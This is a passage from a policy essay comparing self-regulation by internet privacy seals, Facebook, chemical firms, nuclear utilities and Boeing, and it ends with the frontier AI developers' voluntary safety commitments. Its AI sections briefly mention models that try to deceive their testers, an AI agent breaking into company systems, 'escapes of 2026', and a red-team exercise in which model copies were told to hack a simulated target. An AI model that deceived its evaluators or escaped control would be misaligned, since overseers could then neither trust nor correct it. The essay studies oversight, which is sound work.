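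Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with a seal were safer. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems gave websites single-use email addresses to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs that sites offered to check them for spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, 50 of the 924 with TRUSTe's seal (5.4%) proved untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

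A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so seeing the seal should have made a visitor more suspicious of a site.

Economists call this adverse selection, in which an offer mostly attracts the people it is least meant for. A famous retailer gains little from a badge because customers already trust it, but a site that makes its money from junk mail gains a lot if the check is easy to pass. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants told it about themselves, and they paid it up to $7,999 a year, so turning one away cost it money. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

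The study has some weaknesses. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and advertising software, which TRUSTe's rules didn't limit, so a site could obey every rule and still fail. But most visitors wouldn't have known that, and would have taken the badge as a sign of a decent business. Complex sites also have more ways to fail an automated test. Edelman allowed for this by comparing only sites that had sign-up forms or downloads, and the certified sites still did worse.

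When an early version of the study appeared, TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. This is evidence that TRUSTe did some checking, but a company can rewrite its privacy policy without sending less junk mail.

A competing seal, BBBOnLine, had stricter requirements, and only 3 of the 287 sites it certified were untrustworthy. Edelman sees this as a sign that stricter certification can work. The evidence is thin, because the difference from uncertified sites was small enough to be due to chance, and among complex sites the estimate suggested that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. BBBOnLine also struggled as a business, building up a backlog of applicants and eventually closing to new ones.

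In 2014 the FTC brought a case against TRUSTe itself, alleging that between 2006 and 2013 the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it promised, while the sites kept displaying its seal. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, which is less than $200 for each missed recheck. If a recheck cost more than that, TRUSTe would have saved money by skipping it even if it were certain to be caught, and for years nobody caught it.

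### Facebook's two orders

Facebook is a better test of government enforcement, because it was under a legal order from the FTC when its worst privacy failures happened. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users by making information public that they had marked as private, letting apps see far more data than they needed, and falsely claiming to certify the security of "Verified Apps". The settlement, which became final in 2012, banned further deception and required Facebook to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings. An outside assessor had to review its privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

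The FTC imposed no fine because it generally can't fine a company for a first deception, and can seek penalties only once the company has broken an order. A company that weighs costs and benefits can therefore treat a first offence as costing almost nothing.

The data breach that made Facebook notorious began with a researcher's personality quiz app. The app collected data from the roughly 270,000 people who installed it and, as Facebook's rules then allowed, from their friends. The researcher passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and the firm used the data to build profiles of voters. As many as 87 million people were affected, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*.

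The outside assessor, the accounting firm PwC, didn't catch the misuse. Facebook chose and paid PwC, which reviewed the two years to February 2017 and found the privacy controls effective. Facebook had known of the misuse since a newspaper reported it in December 2015, but didn't tell the people affected. The scandal broke in 2018 because a whistleblower went to the press, and Facebook then promised a full investigation. Mint's *43 million ‘willful violations’* reports that a New Mexico judge has since found that senior executives pressed staff to keep the investigation's cost down, and that the judge described it as deliberately ineffective.

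In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for breaking the FTC's 2012 order, by far the largest penalty that any privacy regulator had obtained. The new order also required Facebook's board to have a privacy committee and Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally every quarter. The commissioners approved the settlement 3–2. Rohit Chopra objected that it did not change Facebook's business model and gave the company and its executives immunity for violations that the FTC hadn't specified. Rebecca Slaughter wanted to take the company and Zuckerberg to court. The majority replied that the FTC would have spent years in litigation and probably won less.

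The $5 billion penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. But the order had been in force since 2012, and the penalty was only 3% of the roughly $162 billion Facebook took in from 2013 to 2018. Nobody outside Facebook knows how much it earned by misleading people, but the deterrence condition still gives a break-even point. If Facebook had been certain of being caught, breaking the order would have paid as long as it added more than three cents of profit per dollar of revenue. With a one-in-three chance of being caught, one cent would have been enough. That seems easy to reach for a company that sells advertising based on personal data. The penalty did not alarm investors either, and Facebook's shares rose when newspapers reported the sum.

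A much larger penalty came in October 2026, after New Mexico took Facebook's parent company, Meta, to trial over its statements about privacy and harmful content. According to Financial Express' *43 million violations, $25 billion penalty*, the jury found that 26 of the 29 statements it considered were misleading. It counted more than 43 million violations of state law. At up to $5,000 per violation, the penalty came to $219.5 billion, which the judge cut to $25 billion. Meta is appealing.

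New Mexico, a state of about two million people, won five times what the FTC had accepted for the whole country. This weakens the majority's claim that a court would have awarded less, although the state sued under a different law and the award may shrink. The two penalties are closer relative to the company's size. The $25 billion award is about 12% of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion.

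New Mexico's lawyers had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if the sum affected its share price. Associated Press' *Meta Ordered to Pay New Mexico $25 Billion for Deceiving Users* (2026) reports that the shares were up 2% just after the ruling. Investors may have expected a larger award or a successful appeal, and Meta was about to publish its quarterly results. Still, by the state's measure, the penalty was too small.

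The penalty also came very late. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year would treat a $25 billion penalty eleven years away like one of about $9 billion today. The managers who made the decision may have left by then.

### The case for a light touch

Defenders of American policy point to growth. Internet advertising in the United States rose from $267 million in 1996 to $4.6 billion in 1999, according to the FTC, and the country went on to produce most of the world's largest internet companies. The law professor Anupam Chander credits much of this to American law, including Section 230, and his case on Section 230 is strong. A site that carries millions of posts a day can't check each one. If it were liable for them all, it would have to delete anything that drew a complaint, whether true or not, and review sites and video platforms might never have started.

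The argument is weaker for privacy. The European Union has had a general data protection law since 1995 and produced fewer internet giants, but it also had less venture capital and a market divided by language. Weak privacy rules may even have slowed growth by putting people off buying online. The FTC cited an estimate that privacy fears had cost online shops as much as $2.8 billion in sales in 1999.

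Congress could also act when the problem was narrow and the victims sympathetic. In June 1998 the FTC reported to Congress that 89% of children's sites collected personal information from children, while only 23% told children to ask their parents first. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act that October. Sites aimed at children under 13, and sites that know a user is under 13, must get a parent's consent before collecting the child's data. The law has led to large penalties, including $170 million from Google and YouTube in 2019.

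The main weakness of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act is that a general-audience site has few duties if it doesn't know a user's age, so it gains by not finding out. Many platforms banned children under 13 but accepted whatever birth date people typed in. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that the two teenagers in a Los Angeles case against social media companies say they began using YouTube as early as age 3 and other platforms at about 9.

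States have filled some of the gap. Illinois passed a law in 2008 that requires companies to get consent before collecting face scans or fingerprints, and lets people sue over violations. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law, and in 2021 shut down its face recognition system. California passed a general privacy law in 2018 and later set up a dedicated agency to enforce it. By 2025 about twenty states had general privacy laws, though most leave enforcement to the state's attorney general, who has many other duties.

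### Where things stand in 2026

Congress still hasn't passed the general privacy law that the FTC asked for in 2000. It came closest in 2022, when a House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the floor. Another attempt failed in 2024. Both ran into disputes about whether individuals should be able to sue and whether the federal law should override state laws (preemption). State laws have made a federal law more attractive to companies, which want one national rule instead of many, but also harder to pass, because California's representatives don't want a federal law that is weaker than their state's.

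Courts have moved faster than Congress. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta on consecutive days in cases about harm to children (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty. The Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who blamed them for her depression and anxiety. In June, a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and the companies appealed.

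The plaintiffs got around Section 230 by blaming design features that the companies built themselves, such as autoplay and infinite scroll, instead of what other users posted. That gives some support to Lina Khan's argument that existing laws cover AI companies. But higher courts could still decide that Section 230 blocks such claims, and the companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

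The verdicts have made settling more attractive. In August Meta agreed to pay nearly all the states up to $18 billion (some reports say $17.1 billion) and to change Facebook and Instagram. Morris adds in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* that the payments run over ten years and that Meta will withhold $5.3 billion unless TikTok and YouTube make similar deals. This is an example of the collective action problem from the first section, because Meta doesn't want to bear a cost that its rivals escape. Even if Meta pays the full sum, the average yearly payment will be less than 1% of its current annual revenue.

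Individual claims could cost more. About 9,800 are pending against the four largest companies, and Meta reportedly paid a total of $7 million to two teenagers shortly before and during jury selection in the second Los Angeles trial. If every claim settled for the same average, the total would be about $34 billion. Most will probably settle for less, since companies pay more to avoid an imminent trial. But private lawsuits have one advantage over a regulator, because a company can't end them by winning over a single agency.

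### What carries over to AI

AI developers probably won't have the protection that Section 230 gave platforms. The law covers information that somebody else provides, while a chatbot composes its own answers, and both Cox and Wyden have said they don't think their law covers generative AI. The courts haven't settled the question. If they agree with Cox and Wyden, people harmed by a chatbot could sue its developer from the start instead of spending decades looking for a way around the law.

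Lawsuits depend on somebody noticing the harm. The 87 million people in the Cambridge Analytica case could not tell that their data had been improperly shared. Some AI harms are easier to notice. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company has a fair chance of finding out. But a developer can learn in testing that its model can help with a bioweapon, or has tried to deceive its testers, without anyone outside hearing of it. The public would then be as unaware as Facebook's users were in 2015, and an assessor whom the developer chooses and pays may do no better than PwC did at Facebook.

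The government also had time to correct its mistakes on internet privacy. When the FTC gave the industry another year in 1999, the result was another year of poor privacy, and Congress could still have passed a law afterwards. Nobody can take back leaked data, but companies can change their settings and compensate people. Correcting mistakes afterwards could also work for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but not for an epidemic that somebody started with a model's help, because a judgment eleven years later would do little good.

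AI is easier to regulate than internet privacy in that fewer firms are involved. The FTC had to sample the web because it couldn't inspect every site, and good practice at the largest companies didn't spread to the thousands of smaller ones. There are perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers, so a regulator could put inspectors in all of them. The regulator would lose much of that advantage if a developer published a dangerous model for anyone to download, because it would then have to watch the model's users as well.

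## Self-policing in chemicals, nuclear power and aircraft certification

Accidents involving chemical plants, nuclear reactors and airliners can kill many people at once, so they are closer to the worst fears about frontier AI than a leak of Facebook data is. In the United States, all three industries have done part of their own policing. Chemical companies wrote their own code and barely enforced it. Nuclear plant owners inspect one another's plants, and a federal agency also oversees them. Aviation uses delegated regulation, in which the regulator lets a manufacturer's employees approve much of their employer's work.

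### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas leaking from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

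In 1989 the main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but not the results a company should achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without setting an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less office paper. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

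King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. Since 1987, American manufacturers have had to report their toxic releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. The study used reports from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms, for 1987 to 1996. It compared the firms in three steps:

1. Weight each chemical by its toxicity. A pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, because companies must report a spill of one pound of arsenic but only a spill of 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
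2. Predict each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and record how far the actual emissions differ from the prediction.
3. Average these differences across each firm's facilities, and track how the average changes from year to year.

The firms that joined were dirtier than similar firms that didn't, and they then improved more slowly. After 1990 the rest of the industry began improving faster, while members continued at their old pace. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But few firms changed status during the study, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. The safest conclusion is that membership brought no visible improvement, since the evidence is too weak to show that it made companies worse.

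Companies choose whether to join, which makes the effect of membership hard to measure. Firms that expected trouble cutting pollution may have joined for protection, and they would have improved slowly anyway. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tries to separate the effect of membership from the kind of firm that joins. Suppose Dow Chemical comes under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, although nothing else has changed there. If pollution in Louisiana then differs from pollution at similar plants whose owners faced no such pressure, membership is the likely cause.

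They applied this method to data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of reductions.

I would not lean on the exact number.

 

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average change in pollution per employee in most versions of the analysis and rises of 7–9% in a few. The method also assumes that events in New Jersey affect Louisiana only through membership. If Dow moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana to escape the pressure, pollution there would rise, and the estimate would wrongly count that rise as an effect of Responsible Care. Still, neither paper found the average reduction in pollution that the code promised.

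The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on safety. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, against 1.12 at other plants. But after allowing for the kind of firm that joins, the researchers estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69%.

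This evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests. The result is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional threshold, and the effect on fatal accidents could be due to chance. The estimate also implies that without Responsible Care, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, almost four times the rate at other companies' plants. Members may well have run more dangerous plants, but a statistical model is weak evidence for such a big difference.

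All three findings can be true, because the two pollution studies cover routine releases and the third covers emergencies. An accident destroys a company's equipment and exposes the company to lawsuits and higher insurance costs. Preventing accidents often depends on managers' attention, and workers have strong reasons to help. Cutting routine pollution usually means buying new equipment, and most of the benefit goes to the neighbours. Responsible Care seems to have helped companies do what was already in their financial interest. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that members avoided $180 million to $800 million a year in property damage, or roughly $170,000 to $770,000 per plant.

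From 2005 the association required members to get outside certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents, and *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found none on emissions. This suggests that the lack of checking was not the main problem. A likely reason for the results is that the certifiers audited management procedures, and a company can pass such an audit without lowering its emissions if the code doesn't require it to.

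The programme did help with the problem that had prompted it. Barnett and King found that after it began, an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the share prices of the others. That helped investors, but it probably also gave companies less reason to worry about careless members.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation but destroyed much of the public's confidence in nuclear power. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts that the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the advice of a presidential panel. Every American utility that runs a reactor belongs to it.

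The standard account is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title describes the reactor owners' position, since a second serious accident at any plant could have led the government to close every plant. Federal law also ties the owners together financially by requiring each of them to contribute to victims' compensation after a serious accident, whoever caused it.

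INPO's main tool is peer inspection. Its staff and engineers from other utilities visit a plant, watch people work and look for weaknesses. The teams visited each of 66 sites every two years, and each inspection lasted five to six weeks, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. Utilities help to develop the standards, but INPO has the final say, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

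The inspectors rate each plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public so that staff will speak frankly, but chief executives learn one another's ratings at a closed annual meeting. Criticism is harder for an executive to shrug off in front of peers who would share the cost of an accident at his plant than when it comes from an official. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, also asks to see INPO's reports and considers the ratings when setting premiums.

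This pressure failed for more than two years at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a letter that Austin (1988), the utility's president, forwarded to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO's inspectors reported declining performance in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant the lowest rating, and Pate told the utility's chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". In October 1986 the rating rose one step. The NRC was also worried, and its chairman met the chief executive privately that November.

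On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. Neither INPO's inspections nor the NRC's had uncovered this. Six General Electric engineers, whom the utility had hired to make the operators more professional, reported the sleeping to the NRC after complaining to managers without success. Witnesses interviewed by the utility described rubber-band fights in the control room and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

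Even then, the management changed little. INPO gave the plant its lowest rating again in September 1987. In January 1988 Pate wrote to the company's board, blamed senior management for the plant's problems, and asked the board to send copies to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned within weeks and the chief executive left in April, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. The NRC approved a restart in April 1989.

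Pate's criticism in 1986 did not lead to anyone's removal. By 1988 the plant was earning nothing and only the NRC could let it reopen, so the board could no longer ignore him. The campaign group's chronology gives estimates of $250 million to $300 million for the total cost of the shutdown, and the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million. By stopping a plant, the NRC could therefore impose costs about 200 times as large as the fine. King and Lenox cite Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and note that it also helped that there were few utilities and they hardly competed.

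Rees considers INPO a great success, and emergency reactor shutdowns did become much rarer in the two decades after 1979. But the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in a working paper that when almost every firm in an industry joins a self-policing program at about the same time, researchers have no outsiders to compare them with.

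The government regulator, the NRC, was not always willing to step in either. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official's complaint in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO, the industry's own safety body, had missed the damage. The NRC had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection but let the owner delay, and its inspector general later found that it did so in large part to spare the company money.

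### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new airliner is safe before anyone can fly passengers in it. It has long relied on manufacturers' engineers for some of this work, because it cannot employ enough specialists of its own. It used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing and deal with them directly. Under a system that took full effect in 2009, Boeing selected these engineers and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 employees did the work, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 people. (Embedded evaluators at AI companies would be in the opposite position, as outsiders working inside the firm.)

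Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down.

The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of this change, but that key certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training did not. MCAS also relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could set it off. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, yet it asked the FAA for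 permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to the inspector general.

Boeing had a strong commercial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would need no simulator training for the new model, and had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if simulator training was required.

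In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly force down the nose of a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed and killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots of an emergency procedure but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed for the same basic reason and killed 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months.

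In September 2020, the House transportation committee's Democratic majority reported that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and had called the result "catastrophic". Official guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure at times, and 29% said they feared the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers on other safety questions.

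A panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary had concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was basically sound. FAA engineers working from the same Boeing documents might have made the same mistakes. But the simulator result was the sort of information that an engineer working for the FAA should have passed on, and the people who had it depended on Boeing for their careers. The FAA itself made a separate mistake by not grounding the aircraft after the first crash, despite having the risk estimate.

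In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them. Boeing paid a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, the amount prosecutors calculated it had saved by avoiding simulator training. Under the deterrence condition, a penalty equal to the savings offsets the expected gain only if detection is certain.

Boeing's total losses from the crashes and the grounding were far higher, at more than $20 billion. But a saving of $243.6 million outweighs a possible loss of $20 billion if the chance of disaster is below about 1.2%, or one in 80. Managers who were confident in the aircraft could easily have put the chance lower than that, and a penalty that comes only after a fatal crash does little to restrain people who don't expect one.

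### Reform and its limits

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS to the FAA.
- The FAA approves the employees who act on its behalf, and assigns its own advisers to them.
- The FAA has to review the assumptions behind critical design features, including assumptions about pilots, before it delegates them.
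- Managers who put undue pressure on these employees break the law, and whistleblowers have more protection.

In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing's new structure had reduced opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. Nobody died. The failure was in manufacturing, not design, but federal investigators blamed the FAA's oversight as well as Boeing.

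In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one, a Boeing employee pressured a colleague who worked on the FAA's behalf to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the colleague thought it did not meet the standards. The reform act had outlawed such pressure almost three years earlier. The proposed fine is less than half an hour of Boeing's 2024 revenue, which was about $66.5 billion.

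Delegation has nevertheless been growing again. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years. Since the end of September 2025, Boeing's employees have again been able to issue the final safety certificates for some individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA. The FAA had taken over that job in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. It argues that its inspectors can now spend more time watching the production line. That may be a better use of their time, provided that the Boeing employees who sign the certificates can refuse to sign.

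### Why nuclear power did better

The four questions from the first section separate the cases fairly well.

| | Responsible Care | Nuclear power | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the rule specific? | No, companies set their own targets | Mostly, through INPO's standards and the NRC's rules | Yes, but meeting it depended on Boeing's assumptions about pilots |
| Could an outsider see a breach? | Pollution yes, compliance with the code no | INPO and the NRC often could, the public rarely | Only if Boeing's employees told the FAA |
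| Was the expected penalty greater than the gain? | No, the association expelled nobody | Yes, once a shutdown was a real prospect | Probably not in Boeing's eyes, because a crash seemed unlikely |
| Was the enforcer independent? | No | INPO partly, the NRC mostly | Not enough |

A shared reputation was not enough by itself, because the chemical companies had one too. Nuclear utilities also had inspectors who knew the work and could enter the plants, backed by an agency that could close a plant before anyone was hurt. Andrew King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) similarly lists outside coercion and impartial checks among the features of programmes that work.

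The utilities' lack of competition also mattered. Unlike Boeing, which was competing with Airbus, most utilities sold electricity in their own territory at prices that a state commission approved, so an engineer could help another utility fix its reactor without his employer losing customers.

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the presidential commission on the disaster wanted the oil industry to set up something like INPO, in addition to stronger federal regulation. *Oil & Gas Journal* saw obstacles: the oil industry had many more firms and more varied technology than the nuclear industry, companies would worry about their trade secrets, and antitrust law might stop competitors from acting together.

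Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few firms, and a bad enough accident at one could bring strict rules for all of them. In other ways it is closer to the oil and aircraft industries. Its developers compete for the same customers, keep their methods secret and could face antitrust problems if they jointly punished another developer. An AI equivalent of INPO would therefore need more government backing than INPO had, from an agency that could halt training or a release.

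### The missing decades of data

A reasonable objection to comparing AI with these industries is that people in them knew what they were guarding against. Engineers understood how a reactor core melts and which chemicals are poisonous. Aviation had decades of accident records and a numerical standard, under which a catastrophic system failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a frontier model might cause a disaster, so on this view we can learn little about AI from these industries' successes or failures.

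The objection is right about measurement. If each release carried a 3% risk of catastrophe, developers would still have about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of releasing 100 models without one. A hundred clean releases therefore can't comfortably rule out a risk of almost 3% per release, which would be intolerable for an airliner. The problem is worse in practice, because each new model is more capable than the ones that produced the record.

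But the older industries knew less than the objection suggests. MCAS was a new function, and long experience with earlier 737s encouraged Boeing to assume that pilots would cope with it. In nuclear power, some of the knowledge existed but did not reach the operators who needed it. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse and operators misread what was happening. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Eighteen months later a similar sequence melted part of the core at Three Mile Island, where nobody had warned the operators.

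INPO then began collecting reports of such events and sending the lessons to every plant. When operators at Peach Bottom mishandled control rods in 1986, Pate went to Philadelphia to complain that the utility had not trained the operators on similar errors elsewhere. So the nuclear industry's safety data came partly from its inspection system. An AI regulator could start building a similar record from near misses such as the escapes of 2026.

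Leaving safety to the firms is also harder when nobody can say what level of risk is acceptable. The rules then tend to prescribe procedures, as Responsible Care's codes did, and a company can follow procedures without becoming safer. A regulator wouldn't know the acceptable level either, but it could still write specific rules about things it can observe, such as who has access to a model, how soon a developer reports an incident, and whether the developer stops when test results require it.

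## The AI companies' safety promises, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have promised several times to keep their models safe. In July 2023 they told the White House that they would test and protect their models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, they promised to name the risks that would make them stop. Many then published frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with President Trump. All of these commitments are voluntary, so no company pays a fine for breaking one. But some have become expensive to keep, which makes them a fair test of self-regulation.

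### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

- test models for dangerous abilities, using both their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and with one another
- protect model weights, the numbers produced by training, because a thief who copies them can run the model
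- reward outsiders who report security flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and can't do
- research the risks to society
- use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer

The July version of the promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it didn't apply to a new model that just matched OpenAI's GPT-4. The September version instead covered new models more powerful than a company's own previous best.

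Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well the 16 companies had kept their eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each indicator, they searched what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

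The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%), and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives this average as 22.9%, but with 11 zeros and no score above two-thirds, it could not exceed 21%.) Some of those zeros mean little, because several signatories barely develop models and have few weights to protect.

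Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the listed risks, and only those two had agreements to share non-public information with the government. Companies scored highest on average, at 92%, for helping people recognise AI-generated content, but those whose AI doesn't generate sound or images got those points automatically. The eight whose AI does averaged 84%.

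A score based on disclosure can be too low, because a company may keep a promise without publishing the evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything, and a detailed account of a company's security could help a thief. Still, at least one company disclosed something on each of the weight-security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

The score can also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct conflicted with that step. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The FTC's staff had the same difficulty with websites' privacy policies in 2000.

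The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and the September group 45%, though both had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that suited the commitments. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, by contrast, attracted dirtier firms. In both cases, comparing members with one another or with outsiders is a poor way to judge what membership changed.

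### Seoul and the safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments were much stronger on paper. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, but chose those thresholds itself. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below them.

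By February 2025, METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, could list frameworks from eight companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They mostly work like this:

1. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon.
2. It tests each new model for that capability.
3. If a model comes close, the developer strengthens its safeguards, for example by blocking certain requests or guarding the weights better.
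4. If the safeguards aren't ready, it delays the model.

Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes a test at Anthropic in late 2024 in which an employee launched a thousand copies of a model, each instructed to hack into a simulated target and steal data. At the time, Anthropic's framework promised a delay if a model came too close to certain dangerous capabilities. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, warned in the same article that without "hard constraints" a company in a race could easily persuade itself to cut its safety work short.

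SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded twelve safety frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had put a number on the risk it would accept or said which capabilities would make it pause development, even though the main purpose of these frameworks is to say when a company will stop. SaferAI's standard is demanding, since nobody can yet calculate the risk from a frontier model as engineers do for an aircraft part. But a company doesn't need that calculation to name the test result that would make it pause.

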